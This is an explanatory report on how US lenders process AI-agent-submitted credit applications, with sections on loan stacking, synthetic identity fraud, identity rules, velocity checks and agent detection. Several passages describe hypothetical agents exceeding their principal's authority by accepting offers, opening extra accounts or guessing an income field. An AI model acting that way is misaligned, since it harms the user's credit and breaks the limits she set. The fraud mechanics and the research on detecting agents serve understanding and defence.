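# How lenders and identity checks can cope with financial applications submitted by AI agents

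## What is an agent-submitted application, and what happens to it at a lender?

An agent-submitted application is a request for credit or an account that an AI agent fills in and sends, with or without a person's authority. An AI agent is software that works towards a goal through steps nobody has scripted. If told to find a loan, it can open a lender's website, read the questions, look up the answers in a person's files and submit the form. Its principal is the person or business it acts for. Such software can save an honest borrower paperwork, but it can also let a fraudster send far more forms than anyone could type.

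The US legal definition of a credit application is broad enough to cover one that software has filled in. Regulation B, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule against discrimination in lending, defines an application as any oral or written request for credit that follows the lender's procedures for that type of credit. The definition does not specify who must write the request. The applicant is the person who asks for the credit or who may become liable for the debt. Software cannot owe money, so the applicant is still the person or business behind the agent, if there is one.

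### One loan, from the form to the credit report

Suppose a nurse with a credit score of 700 wants to borrow $10,000 to pay off two credit cards. The loan is unsecured, meaning she pledges no house or car that the lender could seize. The amount is about the average for new loans to "prime" borrowers, who score between 661 and 720 on a common scale, according to TransUnion's *Q2 2026 Highlights Unsecured Personal Loans* (2026). The nurse gives an agent her payslips and personal details and tells it to get the loan.

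The agent begins with the form on a lender's website, which asks for the applicant's name, address, date of birth, Social Security number, income and employer. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the official commentary on Regulation B's definitions, leaves each lender free to design its own application process and decide what information to ask for.

The company that runs the website may not be the lender. According to the credit-rating agency KBRA, the US lending platform Upstart supplies the online application, credit model and verification process that partner banks use to make loans under their own underwriting standards. Investors buy securities paid from the loan repayments. A single $10,000 loan can therefore involve a platform, a bank and investors, as well as the borrower and her agent.

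Many online lenders show a rate before they ask for a full application. To do so, they check the nurse's file at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports to lenders. This check is a soft inquiry, as Upstart's *Soft vs. hard credit inquiries* notes. The CFPB's *What's a credit inquiry?* also classes a lender's review of its existing accounts and a person's request for their own report as soft inquiries. None of these affects a credit score. A hard inquiry typically follows an actual application for credit, and it does affect the score, because most scoring models consider how recently and how often a person has applied.

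An agent could collect rates from twenty lenders without moving the nurse's score, and none of the twenty would see the other soft inquiries on her file. Twenty full applications would leave twenty hard inquiries for the next lender to see. But whether a request legally counts as an application depends on how the lender responds, not on the type of credit inquiry or what the nurse or her agent calls the request. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that evaluates the nurse's details at the rate-check stage, decides to decline her and tells her so has treated her inquiry as an application, and must send the notices required for a refusal.

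The lender then checks the nurse's identity, which is part of what the industry calls "know your customer" (KYC). The Customer Identification Program Rule (CIP Rule) requires a bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. Software compares the nurse's name, birth date, address and Social Security number with other records, and the lender may also ask for a picture of her driving licence.

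The lender also obtains a fraud score, often from a specialist vendor. It estimates how likely the application is to be false, unlike a credit score, which estimates how likely the nurse is to repay. The inputs can include the device that sent the form, the age of the email address and the number of other recent applications with the same phone number.

The lender then orders the full credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a permissible purpose for this, according to Upstart's risk disclosures (reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*), and a loan application is one. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender should request the report promptly after receiving the application. Some lenders make the hard inquiry at this point, while others wait until the borrower accepts an offer.

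In underwriting, the lender estimates how likely the nurse is to repay and sets an amount and an interest rate. It may check her income against payroll or bank records. Upstart describes much the same sequence in a filing with the US securities regulator: the form, verification of what the borrower entered, underwriting, an electronic offer and signed documents. In February 2026 Upstart said that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. That share covers only loans made through its platform, so it doesn't measure how often staff reviewed applications that were refused.

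The lender can approve the request, refuse it or offer different terms. America's Credit Unions' *Inquiries, Applications & Regulation B*, guidance from a trade association, puts the deadline for telling the applicant its decision at 30 days after the lender has all the information it normally considers. An automated lender usually answers within minutes. The nurse, or her agent, signs the documents electronically, and the money often reaches her bank account by the next business day.

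Last, the lender sends a record of the loan to one or more credit bureaus. Lenders generally do this in monthly batches, so a new loan can be missing from the borrower's credit file for weeks after the money arrives. This delay is called the reporting lag. TransUnion (2026) allows for this lag in its statistics by counting new loans one quarter late, which is a cautious margin for a national total but a poor guide to the delay on a typical loan. During the lag, a second lender that orders the nurse's report may see a hard inquiry but no new debt. Loan stacking, which means taking several loans before any of the lenders can see the other loans, depends on this gap.

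### Four situations behind the same form

Suppose the lender has received the nurse's name, birth date, Social Security number and address, an income of $78,000, and a request for $10,000. An agent filled in every field. At least four different situations could have produced that form.

The nurse may have told the agent to apply, given only true information, and intend to repay the loan. If so, the lender would gain nothing by rejecting her for using software.

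Or she may have authorised the agent and be dishonest herself. She might earn $52,000 and have told the agent to enter the higher figure, or she might have given her correct income but not plan to make a single payment. Both are first-party fraud, in which someone applies under their own identity but misstates facts or does not intend to repay. The agent may have done nothing more than copy the number it was given.

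The nurse may also know nothing about the loan, because someone bought her details after a data breach and had an agent apply with them. This is third-party fraud, the use of another real person's identity without permission. A fraudster can also apply under a synthetic identity, a fabricated person built from a mixture of details, often including some real ones, so the named applicant doesn't exist and can't report the fraud.

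An agent can go beyond the task it was given, a problem that hardly arises when people fill in their own forms. The nurse is real and honest, but she may have asked for a comparison of rates and the agent accepted an offer, or she wanted one loan and it applied for three. Gorelov's December 2025 opinion piece, *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, gives the hypothetical example of a consumer who tells an assistant to keep searching for credit cards with lower rates and to move her balances whenever it finds one. The agent could open account after account and damage her credit score. Her instruction was genuine, but she may never have wanted the particular accounts that resulted. An agent that filled a blank income field with a guess would create a similar problem, because the application would contain a false statement that no person decided to make.

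The lender sees the same entries each time, even though the situations differ in whether the nurse gave permission, how far that permission went, whether the entries are true and what she intends to do with the money. A standard form records little of this beyond her own assurance.

The usual checks help with only some of these questions. A payroll record can expose an inflated income. A thief will often want the money sent to an account that the nurse does not control, so checking who owns the receiving account can catch some stolen identities. Neither check catches a borrower who gives accurate details but plans to default. Nor do they catch an agent that has gone beyond what the nurse authorized, because the identity is genuine, the income is correct and the money goes to the nurse's own account.

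A later default doesn't show whether the borrower meant to repay, either. TransUnion's *Consumer Credit Industry Insights* found that 4.12% of people with unsecured personal loans were at least 60 days behind in the third quarter of 2026, the highest third-quarter reading since 2010. Most of them are presumably short of money, but the figure would also include anyone who never meant to repay, and a lender often has no good way to tell them apart.

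### The web form and the lender-provided channel

How much a lender can learn about an agent depends partly on how the agent reaches it.

An agent that uses the public web form operates a browser much as a person would, loading the page, filling in the boxes and clicking through to the end. The lender receives the completed form and some technical data about the browser and device, but it may not realize that software filled in the form. Nobody has told the lender which company runs the agent or what the principal allowed it to do, so the lender has to infer this.

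A lender can instead provide a channel meant for software, usually an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends structured data to another. Loan-comparison websites have sent borrowers' details to lenders this way for years. The lender decides who may connect, so it can make the agent's operator register first, require a statement of whom the agent acts for and what it may accept, and cut off an operator whose applications turn out badly. Such a channel would help most with the agent that oversteps its permission. If the request included the nurse's permission to "compare rates only" in a form the lender could check, the lender could refuse to treat the agent's acceptance as hers.

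The official channel does much less about dishonest people. A borrower can lie about her income through an API too. A fraudster with stolen details has no reason to register while the public form stays open, and lenders can hardly close that form because their human customers use it to apply. A lender that sees only well-behaved agents in the official channel therefore learns little about the agents outside it.

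A ban on agents in the website's terms may also have less effect than it seems. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender's "procedures" include its actual practices as well as its stated ones. For example, if a lender officially accepts only written applications but also makes decisions on oral requests, its procedures cover both. By the same reasoning, a lender that prohibits agents but routinely decides on forms they have filled in would struggle to argue that those forms were never applications. The commentary does not mention software, so this is an extension of its logic and not a settled rule.

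The company behind the agent could also have legal duties. Regulation B treats anyone who regularly refers applicants to lenders, or selects lenders for them, as a creditor for some purposes, even if they play no part in the credit decision. The commentary gives real estate agents, car dealers and home builders as examples, and applies to them the general rules against discriminating against applicants or discouraging them. A company whose agent chooses lenders for its users does something similar, although the commentary's examples all predate AI agents.

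### How many applications lenders handle

Lenders rely on automated checks because the market is too large for them to telephone every applicant and ask what they had authorised. TransUnion reported that Americans owed $281 billion on unsecured personal loans in mid-2026, 9.6% more than a year earlier, and that 26.9 million people held 33.3 million open loans. Lenders made 6.4 million new loans in the first quarter of 2026 and about 28 million in the year to March, or roughly 77,000 a day. Fintech companies, whose business is mostly online, made 45% of the first-quarter loans, up from 39.8% a year before, while traditional banks made 10.8%.

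Applications far outnumber loans. Upstart made 428,056 loans in the third quarter of 2025 and reported that 20.6% of requests had ended in a loan, which implies about 2.1 million requests in three months, or some 23,000 a day. Scaling this figure up to the whole market would be unwise, because other lenders will have different ratios and one person may appear in several lenders' counts. But it does indicate the load on a single large platform, and that load is growing. Upstart made a record 558,000 loans in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026), and the company said that a new system for running its underwriting models processed applications 65% faster.

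If staff had spent ten minutes on each of those 2.1 million requests, Upstart would have needed about 670 people working full time for the whole quarter. The cost of checks is even harder to cover on small loans. Subprime borrowers, with scores of 600 or below, took about 38% of new personal loans in the first quarter of 2026, and their average new loan was roughly $2,260. The interest on a loan of that size has to cover the cost of checking both that borrower and the several applicants who never became customers.

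## How do loan stacking and synthetic identity fraud work?

Loan stacking exploits a delay in credit records, and the borrower can be a real person who answers every question truthfully. Synthetic identity fraud puts false information into those records. The fraudster invents a borrower and may spend years building that borrower a good credit history. Both practices are older than AI agents, and much of the evidence on them dates from when people typed their own applications.

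### Six loans in one day

Suppose a man earns $6,000 a month before tax and already pays $1,500 a month on a car loan and credit cards. On Monday morning he applies to six online lenders for $15,000 each. Each lender calculates his debt-to-income ratio, the share of his monthly income that goes to debt payments, and rejects anyone whose ratio would exceed 40%. A five-year loan of $15,000 at 14% interest costs about $349 a month, so one new loan would raise his ratio from 25% to about 31%. All six lenders approve him, and by Tuesday he has $90,000.

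His new payments come to about $2,094 a month, and his true ratio is 60%. If the lenders had considered him one at a time, each knowing about the earlier loans, the second loan would have raised his ratio to 37%. The third would have raised it to 42%, so that lender would have turned him down and he would have borrowed $30,000. He got the other $60,000 only because six lenders, each following its own rules, looked at the same credit file on the same day.

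The man may not have lied, either. If he sent all six forms before accepting any offer, he could have listed his existing debts accurately on each one.

The loans then stay hidden from other lenders for weeks, because a lender that pays out on Tuesday may not report the loan until the end of the month. The first payment is usually due about a month after funding, so a borrower who never intended to repay can spend all the money before missing a payment.

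Hard inquiries should give lenders some warning of loan stacking, but they can appear too late. LendingClub and Prosper, two large online lenders, told Reuters that they began with soft checks and made a hard one just before funding (*This Is the Latest Threat to Online Lenders*, Fortune, 2016). OnDeck, which lends to small businesses, said it made only soft checks. Gilles Gade, the chief executive of Cross River Bank, said in the same article that a hard check could take about 30 days to show up on a credit report. If six lenders all wait until just before funding to make a hard check, each may look at the file before the other five inquiries are on it. Even when five recent inquiries do appear, they are weak evidence of stacking, because a borrower who is only comparing offers can leave the same record.

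Some loans never appeared on credit reports. A spokeswoman for LendUp, which made high-interest instalment loans, told Reuters that not every lender in its industry reported to the bureaus. Experian's *Stacking, the Invisible Threat in Online Lending* (2016) describes the same problem with small-business loans. Both descriptions are ten years old, and reporting may have improved since. But there is still a delay before new accounts appear. Equifax's *How Loan Stacking Can Impact Lenders and Consumers* (2026) gives the example of someone who opens three credit cards in a day, before the first one shows up on a credit report.

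### Borrowers who never meant to repay, and borrowers who ran short

Equifax, a large US credit bureau, defines loan stacking as borrowing from several lenders at once without intending to repay. Other writers, and this report, use the term for any rapid borrowing from several lenders. Fraud Practice's *Superior Credit Consumers are Highest Risk Loan Stackers* (2021), for example, includes thieves who borrow in a victim's name, people who borrow in their own name and plan to default, and people who expect to repay every loan. The narrower definition is hard to apply because a lender can't observe intent when it approves a loan.

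A deliberate stacker has to apply quickly, because the scheme stops working once the first loan appears on his credit file. But borrowers in distress tend to add loans over months or years. Reuters interviewed a pizzeria owner who had started stacking about five years earlier to keep his business going, using each new loan to help pay for the one before. OnDeck lent to him in 2014, knowing he had at least one other loan, and required him to pay it off. A year later it refused him because he had since taken on more debt. He then borrowed from another company at 39% interest, with his house as collateral. That lender said its longer loan had cut his payments from 44% of the business's revenue to 12%.

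His story shows no sign of fraud, and the reporting lag had little to do with it, since OnDeck knew about other debts both times. Online lending executives and investors told Fortune that some merchant cash advance firms, which lend mainly against a business's expected revenue, looked for customers like him by searching databases of existing business loans for people who might take another.

Consumers can also take on several debts simply because they need cash. TransUnion's *Consumers with Significant Liquidity Needs Often Access Alternative and Traditional Credit Markets* found that people who took their first small or short-term "alternative" loan were noticeably more likely to open traditional credit within a month. Traditional credit files usually omit these alternative loans, so a bank may miss them no matter how long it waits. An agent that accepts three loan offers when its user wanted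 one would accidentally produce a similar pattern.

Unplanned stacking also weakens a precaution that many lenders now rely on. According to TransUnion's *Q2 2026 CIIR Consumer Lending Report* (2026), lenders are expanding further into the subprime market while keeping each higher-risk loan small. This limits what one lender can lose but not what the borrower owes in total, so someone who could have repaid one small loan can end up unable to repay five.

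### How common stacking is, and how much of it is fraud

The most widely quoted statistics on loan stacking come from TransUnion, another large bureau, and date from October 2016. TransUnion (2016) reported that, on average, 4.5% of borrowers took out more than one personal loan on the same day. A *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted by JL (2016), specified that these loans were unsecured and added that stacking had more than doubled between 2013 and 2015. It also reported that borrowers who took a second loan within 15 days were four times as likely to be "later identified as fraudsters", and that those who took a third were ten times as likely. DeBanked's *More Loans, More Fraud?* (2016) applies the same 15-day window to the figure for third loans.

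None of the three accounts gives a sample size or explains who classified borrowers as fraudsters, or how. The classification matters because a lender is presumably more likely to suspect fraud when someone has defaulted on three loans than on one. TransUnion published the 4.5% figure in a press release for a new product that detects stacking, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem. The release did say that only some forms of stacking are fraudulent.

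The multiples also mean little without a starting rate, which the accounts leave out. Suppose lenders eventually label 0.5% of ordinary borrowers as fraudsters. Ten times that is 5%, so a lender that refused everyone who took three loans would turn away 95 honest borrowers for every 5 fraudsters. If the starting rate were 3%, the rate for triple borrowers would be 30%, and the lender would turn away 70 honest borrowers for every 30 fraudsters.

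Other data from the period suggest that stacking accounted for a limited part of lenders' losses. A 2015 TransUnion study of fintech lenders, which deBanked quotes, traced $39 million of $497 million in charge-offs (debts that lenders no longer expect to collect) to stacked loans, or about 8%. TransUnion also found that 11.02% of personal loans from 2015 with "characteristics of online fraud", a category that includes fraudulent stacking, were at least 90 days late at the end of 2016. That is a bad result for a lender, but it suggests that most loans with those characteristics were not in serious arrears.

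Fraud Practice cites TransUnion data in which stacked loans to prime borrowers were only 3.2% more likely to default than other prime loans. The difference was 10.5% among superprime borrowers, who have the highest credit scores. Fraud Practice suspects that identity thieves cause the larger gap, because a stolen identity with an excellent score can get bigger loans. These modest differences don't necessarily conflict with the fourfold figure, because if fraudsters are rare among borrowers, their number can quadruple without changing the overall default rate much.

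How quickly someone applies for loans appears to predict default better than how many loans they have. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, found a default rate of 2.8% when the applicant had submitted one application in the past hour, 6.3% when the loan was the second application in that hour, and 18.2% when it was the third. Even among applicants with three applications, most did not default, and those who did were not all dishonest. The figures also come from a time when submitting three loan applications in an hour took some effort.

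### How a fraudster builds a borrower

The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) describes the crime as combining pieces of personal information to make up a person or organisation, for use in "a dishonest act for personal or financial gain". Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers are primary elements, which together usually identify one person. Addresses, phone numbers and email accounts can only support an identity that the primary elements have established. The Federal Reserve asked 12 fraud experts to help write the definition because companies were using so many different ones, and its *Toolkit Module 1* dates the definition to April 2021.

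The definition of synthetic identity fraud covers more than unpaid loans. Some people use a synthetic identity to escape a bad credit history. Others want a job, a flat or a bank account they can't get under their own details, and they intend to pay their bills. The Federal Reserve calls this "fraud for living". A lender may therefore have customers with synthetic identities who never cause it a loss.

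The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes five stages that fraudsters who do plan to default usually go through.

To create a synthetic identity, a fraudster buys personal information stolen in data breaches or makes it up. A typical mixture is a real Social Security number with an invented name and birth date. The number often belongs to a child, an elderly person or someone who is homeless, because these people seldom check their credit. In 2025, 78% of US data breaches exposed full Social Security numbers, according to TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026). Invented numbers have also become harder to spot since June 2011, when the government began assigning Social Security numbers at random to protect them. The first three digits of a newer number no longer indicate a state that a lender could compare with what the applicant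 says.

The fraudster first applies for credit under an invented name. The lender asks a credit bureau for the applicant's file and typically refuses the application because the bureau has none. But the inquiry causes the bureau to open a file under that name, which the next lender that asks will find.

The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, in some cases a high-risk one, approves. The first account may be small, but it lets the fraudster build a credit history by making payments on time.

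**Piggybacking** means building credit through someone else's account. A cardholder can add another person as an authorised user, as parents often do for their children, and the account's good record can then help that person's credit. Fraudsters pay strangers with good credit to add a synthetic identity, or they add it to the account of an older synthetic identity. ID Analytics estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities used piggybacking. Even with this help, building up the credit can take months or years.

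Once the limits are high enough, the fraudster draws all the available credit and disappears, which is known as a **bust-out**. Some empty the same account twice. They pay off the balance with a fake cheque, or claim that an identity thief ran up the charges, and then spend up to the limit again before the lender finds out.

Fraudsters can combine stacking with synthetic identities at this last stage. Equifax uses the term "clean fraud" for using an apparently legitimate identity to take loans from several lenders on the same day, according to the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender*. A fraudster using an invented identity with a good credit score can do everything that the man with six loans did, and the lenders will have no real borrower to contact afterwards.

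A fraudster may still be able to use the identity after the bust-out. In credit washing, the fraudster disputes the unpaid debts, claiming that an identity thief ran them up. If the dispute succeeds, the lender still bears the loss, but the debts no longer count toward the credit score, which can recover. TransUnion reports that the charge-offs consumers had removed from scoring through such disputes totaled $2.2 billion at the end of 2025, 138% more than a year earlier. Real victims of identity theft file the same disputes, so the share of that total due to credit washing is unknown.

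### A ring with 7,000 invented people

In 2013 the US Justice Department charged 18 people in New Jersey with running a credit card scheme of this kind for about ten years. The ring worked across 28 states and eight countries. It created more than 7,000 synthetic identities and used them to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards. The Federal Reserve's summary of the case links to the criminal complaint.

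The ring combined fake personal details with Social Security numbers that the government had not yet issued, so many of the identities contained no real person's information. It kept 1,800 mailing addresses to receive the cards, about one for every four identities. Most of the cards began with low limits, which the ring raised by making small purchases and regular payments. It also placed classified ads offering to pay consumers to add the invented people to their accounts.

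The ring also set up 80 sham companies. Some obtained card terminals and charged the cards for sales that never happened, which turned credit limits into cash. The companies also posed as lenders. They opened credit lines for the synthetic identities, backdated accounts so that new customers appeared to be long-standing ones, and sent false repayment records to the credit bureaus that real lenders relied on for part of their evidence.

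The ring had stolen more than $200 million by the time investigators uncovered it, and some industry experts suspect the true figure was close to $1 billion. The lower figure is about $29,000 per identity and $8,000 per card. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charges against a few.

A scheme of this size took a lot of routine work. People had to use and make payments on thousands of cards, collect post from 1,800 addresses, and replace the sham companies whenever a payment processor closed their accounts.

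### Why nobody complains

A person whose identity has been stolen will often notice a strange bill or a call from a debt collector and tell the bank. A synthetic identity has no such person to report the fraud, and the statements go to an address the fraudster controls. If the Social Security number belongs to a child, the family may learn of the problem only when the child turns 18 and applies for a car or student loan. Lenders and credit bureaus generally presume the first person to build credit under a number is its rightful holder, so the real owner then has to prove the number is theirs.

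The lender has an account that someone paid on time for two years, then ran up to the limit and abandoned. A customer who lost a job or fell ill could leave the same record. The lender will eventually charge off the debt, and it may see little point in paying someone to investigate. The Federal Reserve notes that some institutions book such a default as a credit loss and others as a fraud loss, depending on their policies. Lenders may also sell the debt to a collection agency for part of its value.

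A deliberate stacker borrows in his own name, so there is no identity theft victim to report him either. Each of the six lenders has a customer who owes it $15,000, and may never discover that he owes $90,000 in total.

If a lender records bust-outs as bad debt and builds its fraud model only from confirmed fraud cases, the model will leave out those bust-outs and be worse at recognising the next one. ID Analytics estimated that traditional fraud models missed 85% to 95% of the applicants it had identified as likely synthetics. The company sold a competing detection method, but even a much lower figure would leave most of the problem out of lenders' fraud statistics.

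### How much money is at stake

Published figures for synthetic identity fraud in the United States range from $2.4 billion to $40 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each one counts.

The often-repeated figure of $3.3 billion for lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at the end of 2024 comes from a TransUnion press release, which FF News carried as *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*. Exposure means all the credit that synthetic identities could draw on, whether or not they had used it. For example, a synthetic customer with a $10,000 card limit and a $500 balance adds $10,000 to exposure but nothing yet to losses. TransUnion counts car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans, and warns that the true exposure may be larger. Its more recent report puts exposure at $3.1 billion at the end of 2024 and $2.6 billion at the end of 2025.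 *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further fall to $2.4 billion.

The estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion in annual losses has no clear source. The April 2026 Miami Herald article attributes it to "industry estimates" without naming who made them or which losses they included. The same article cites a projection by the consulting firm Deloitte that annual losses could reach $23 billion by 2030. If losses were already between $20 billion and $40 billion, that projection would imply little growth or even a fall, so the two figures almost certainly cover different losses.

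The range also looks too high for the number of synthetic applicants. Equifax puts the average charge-off at about $13,000 per synthetic identity. At that rate, losses of $20 billion would require about 1.5 million bust-outs a year, and $40 billion about 3 million. SentiLink, an identity-verification company, found that synthetic fraud made up an average of 0.58% of applications in the second half of 2025. Its report drew on about 236 million applications, which would mean about 1.4 million were synthetic. Lenders presumably refused many of these, and a single identity can apply repeatedly. SentiLink doesn't see every application in the country, so this is only a rough check. Still, the range probably includes substantial losses besides unpaid loans, if it is based on a calculation at all.

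Two other estimates try to measure lenders' losses. The consulting firm Auriemma Group put them at $6 billion in 2016, with an average charge-off of more than $15,000, which implies up to 400,000 cases. According to the Federal Reserve, the $6 billion was up to a fifth of all credit losses. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* describes a study by Mitek Systems and Datos Insights that puts unsecured credit losses at $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025. The firms probably classify unpaid debts differently, since otherwise losses would have fallen by more than two-thirds between 2016 and 2020. The most defensible figure for US lenders is a few billion dollars a year, plus an unknown amount that they have recorded as ordinary bad debt.

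It is also unclear whether synthetic identity fraud is rising or falling. Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) reports on a LexisNexis Risk Solutions study of more than 100 billion online transactions, which found that synthetic identities featured in 11% of frauds in 2025, eight times the level of the year before. That study covers many kinds of business worldwide. In the United States, SentiLink's synthetic rate fell from about 0.67% to 0.48% of applications during the second half of 2025, and TransUnion's exposure figure was falling too. First-party fraud, which covers people who stack loans in their own names and never mean to repay, was far more common in SentiLink's data, at just over 3% of applications.

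TransUnion suggests fraudsters may be moving from lenders to less prepared targets such as schools, hospitals and government agencies. Lenders may also have become better at rejecting synthetic applicants. But both companies can count only the identities they recognise as synthetic, so their figures would also fall if synthetic identities had become harder to detect.

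## How do lenders check applicants now, and which checks assume human effort?

US banks must verify their borrowers' identities under the Customer Identification Program (CIP) Rule, which federal agencies issued in 2003 to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. This duty applies whether or not a bank loses money to fraud. Lenders also run their own checks to avoid losses, and several of these work only because applying for credit has been slow for a person to do.

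### What the CIP Rule requires

*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, requires a bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. For most Americans, the identification number is their Social Security number. For a credit card, the bank may get these details from a third party instead of the customer. The bank must verify the customer's identity within a "reasonable time" after opening the account, so it can legally pay out a loan before it finishes checking.

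The bank can verify identity with documents, without them, or both. The usual document is an unexpired government identity card with a photograph, such as a driving licence or passport. Digital versions can count too, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Without documents, the bank may contact the customer, ask other financial institutions for references, or compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's file or a public database. Comparing details suits online lenders because software can do it in seconds.

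Whichever method it uses, the bank can form the "reasonable belief" the rule requires without confirming every detail, according to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual federal bank examiners use. Suppose the nurse who wants $10,000 moved last month and the bureau still has her old address. If her name, birth date and Social Security number match, the bank can reasonably believe she is who she claims to be, but it must keep a record of how it resolved any substantial mismatch. If it can't form that belief, its written procedures should cover when to refuse or close the account and when to report suspicious activity to the government.

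A synthetic identity can also pass a comparison with the credit bureau's file. After two years of borrowing, the invented person's details will all match the file, because the fraudster's own applications supplied them. A match shows that the details are consistent but doesn't prove that the person exists. The check works best when a plausible credit history is hard to build. Software could make the necessary small purchases and regular payments, but the fraudster would still have to wait for the history to accumulate.

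The rule also covers only customers, and someone whose loan application the bank denies is not a customer. If a bank turns down a synthetic identity's first application, the rule therefore does not require it to establish that the applicant is real, even though the bank's inquiry opens a file at the credit bureau.

When an agent opens an account for someone else, the examiners' manual treats that person as the customer, so the bank must identify them. The rule was presumably written with human agents in mind, but the same reading would make the nurse the customer when software fills in her form.

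### Which lenders it covers

FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* explains that the customer identification rule applies to banks, savings associations, credit unions and some banks without a federal regulator. Other finance companies are largely exempt. FinCEN's *Mortgage Companies and Brokers* describes separate rules for non-bank mortgage lenders as a first step, which later amendments may extend to other finance companies. The eCFR part on loan and finance companies requires those mortgage lenders to run anti-money-laundering programmes and file reports.

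A non-bank company that makes personal loans in its own name therefore appears to have no duty under the CIP Rule. But many online loans legally come from a partner bank, as Upstart's do, and the rule then applies to the bank. The bank can have another company do the checking but remains responsible for the result.

The CIP Rule may get stricter. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America’s Financial System*, an executive order of May 2026, told regulators to consider stronger customer identification requirements within 180 days. In November FinCEN proposed changes to how banks identify the people who own their business customers. For example, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer number in place of an owner's Social Security number. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the proposal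 doesn't extend to other requirements, so it would leave the CIP Rule unchanged.

A bank can follow the CIP Rule and still lend to a fraudster, because the rule concerns only who the customer is. Lenders use their own fraud controls to look for false incomes, plans to default and stacked loans, and these controls can also catch a false identity that the first check missed.

### Velocity checks

A velocity check flags too many applications that share a detail within a set time. Take a new application and one of its details, k, such as the phone number. Let N be the number of applications, including the new one, that have the same k and arrived within the time window w. The lender flags the new application if N exceeds a threshold t:

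N(k, w) > t

Suppose a lender sets t at 2 and receives six applications one morning. The first three come from a couple and their adult daughter, who saw the same advert and applied on the same tablet. A fraudster sends the other three under invented names.

| Application | Time | Phone | Address | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mother) | 9:00 | 1 | 12 Elm Street | Tablet |
| B (father) | 9:40 | 2 | 12 Elm Street | Tablet |
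| C (daughter) | 10:20 | 3 | 12 Elm Street | Tablet |
| D (invented) | 11:00 | 4 | 3 Oak Avenue | Laptop 1 |
| E (invented) | 11:03 | 4 | 88 Lake Road | Laptop 2 |
| F (invented) | 11:06 | 4 | 41 Hill Street | Laptop 3 |

If k is the device and w is 24 hours, N reaches 3 when the daughter applies, so the lender flags her. The fraudster used three laptops, so N stays at 1 and all three false applications pass. If k is the phone number, the daughter passes and the lender flags F, the third false application. By then, an automated lender may have already approved D and E.

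Running both rules would flag both F and the daughter, and raising t to 3 would clear them both. A one-hour window works better, because only two of the family's applications fall within the hour before 10:20, while the fraudster sent three in six minutes. But this depends on the fraudster being in a hurry. Someone who has to type each form wants to finish quickly, whereas software can easily spread its applications over a whole day.

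Velocity checks also rely on phone numbers and devices being scarce. Automation does little to make phone numbers cheaper, but it can make honest applicants look alike. If a company runs its customers' agents in its own data centre, hundreds of unconnected borrowers may reach a lender from the same few network addresses, and a rule that counts applications per address would flag nearly all of them.

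A lender that counts only its own applications would also miss a loan stacker who sends one form to each lender. ID Analytics, which linked rapid applications to defaults, could presumably see applications to many lenders. It is a vendor, as are the other companies that publish figures on this kind of check. How often a velocity check flags an honest household depends on each lender's choice of k, w and t, which lenders generally keep secret.

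### Device and network fingerprints

A device fingerprint combines characteristics that a browser reveals to a website, such as screen resolution, time zone and installed plugins. It is fairly stable between visits, so a lender can use it to notice when applications under several names come from the same laptop. Websites also use fingerprints, together with details of the network connection, to look for automated visitors.

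AI agents are hard to spot this way because they typically use real browsers. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded how seven AI browsing agents and 56 university students used a website built for the study. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The researchers extracted 418 features from each visitor's browser fingerprint, but these features were of limited use when several agents had the same fingerprint. Some agents run on the user's own computer, so they also have an ordinary home network address. The researchers also tested bot detection from Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, and it caught one of the seven agents.

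Combining more kinds of evidence may help. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes an attempt to identify particular agents from the timing of their traffic, traces in several layers of the network connection and their behaviour in the browser.

Fingerprints remain more useful for linking applications to each other. A fraud ring posing as 500 separate borrowers needs 500 devices or a convincing imitation of them. But Wang and colleagues note that bot operators already alter their browser fingerprints and rotate their network addresses. The study shows how visible today's agents are on a test site, but it didn't measure how often a lender's fingerprint check wrongly links two honest borrowers.

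### Behavioural biometrics

Behavioural biometrics measure how someone fills in a form. Finextra's *Fraud Prevention in Digital Lending*, an opinion piece, lists typing rhythm, touchscreen pressure, scrolling speed, phone tilt and how often the applicant switches tabs. A brief pause before entering the date of birth can be enough to mark an application as risky, because most people don't have to think about their own birthday.

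These signals separated agents from people much better than fingerprints did in the test by Wang and colleagues. Each agent completed about 1,000 trials, divided between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, and the students supplied 546 recordings of the same tasks. Some agents pasted in whole answers. Others jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page, or repeatedly deleted and retyped text. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven agents. Booking a flight, which involves a form with several steps, is the task most like a loan application.

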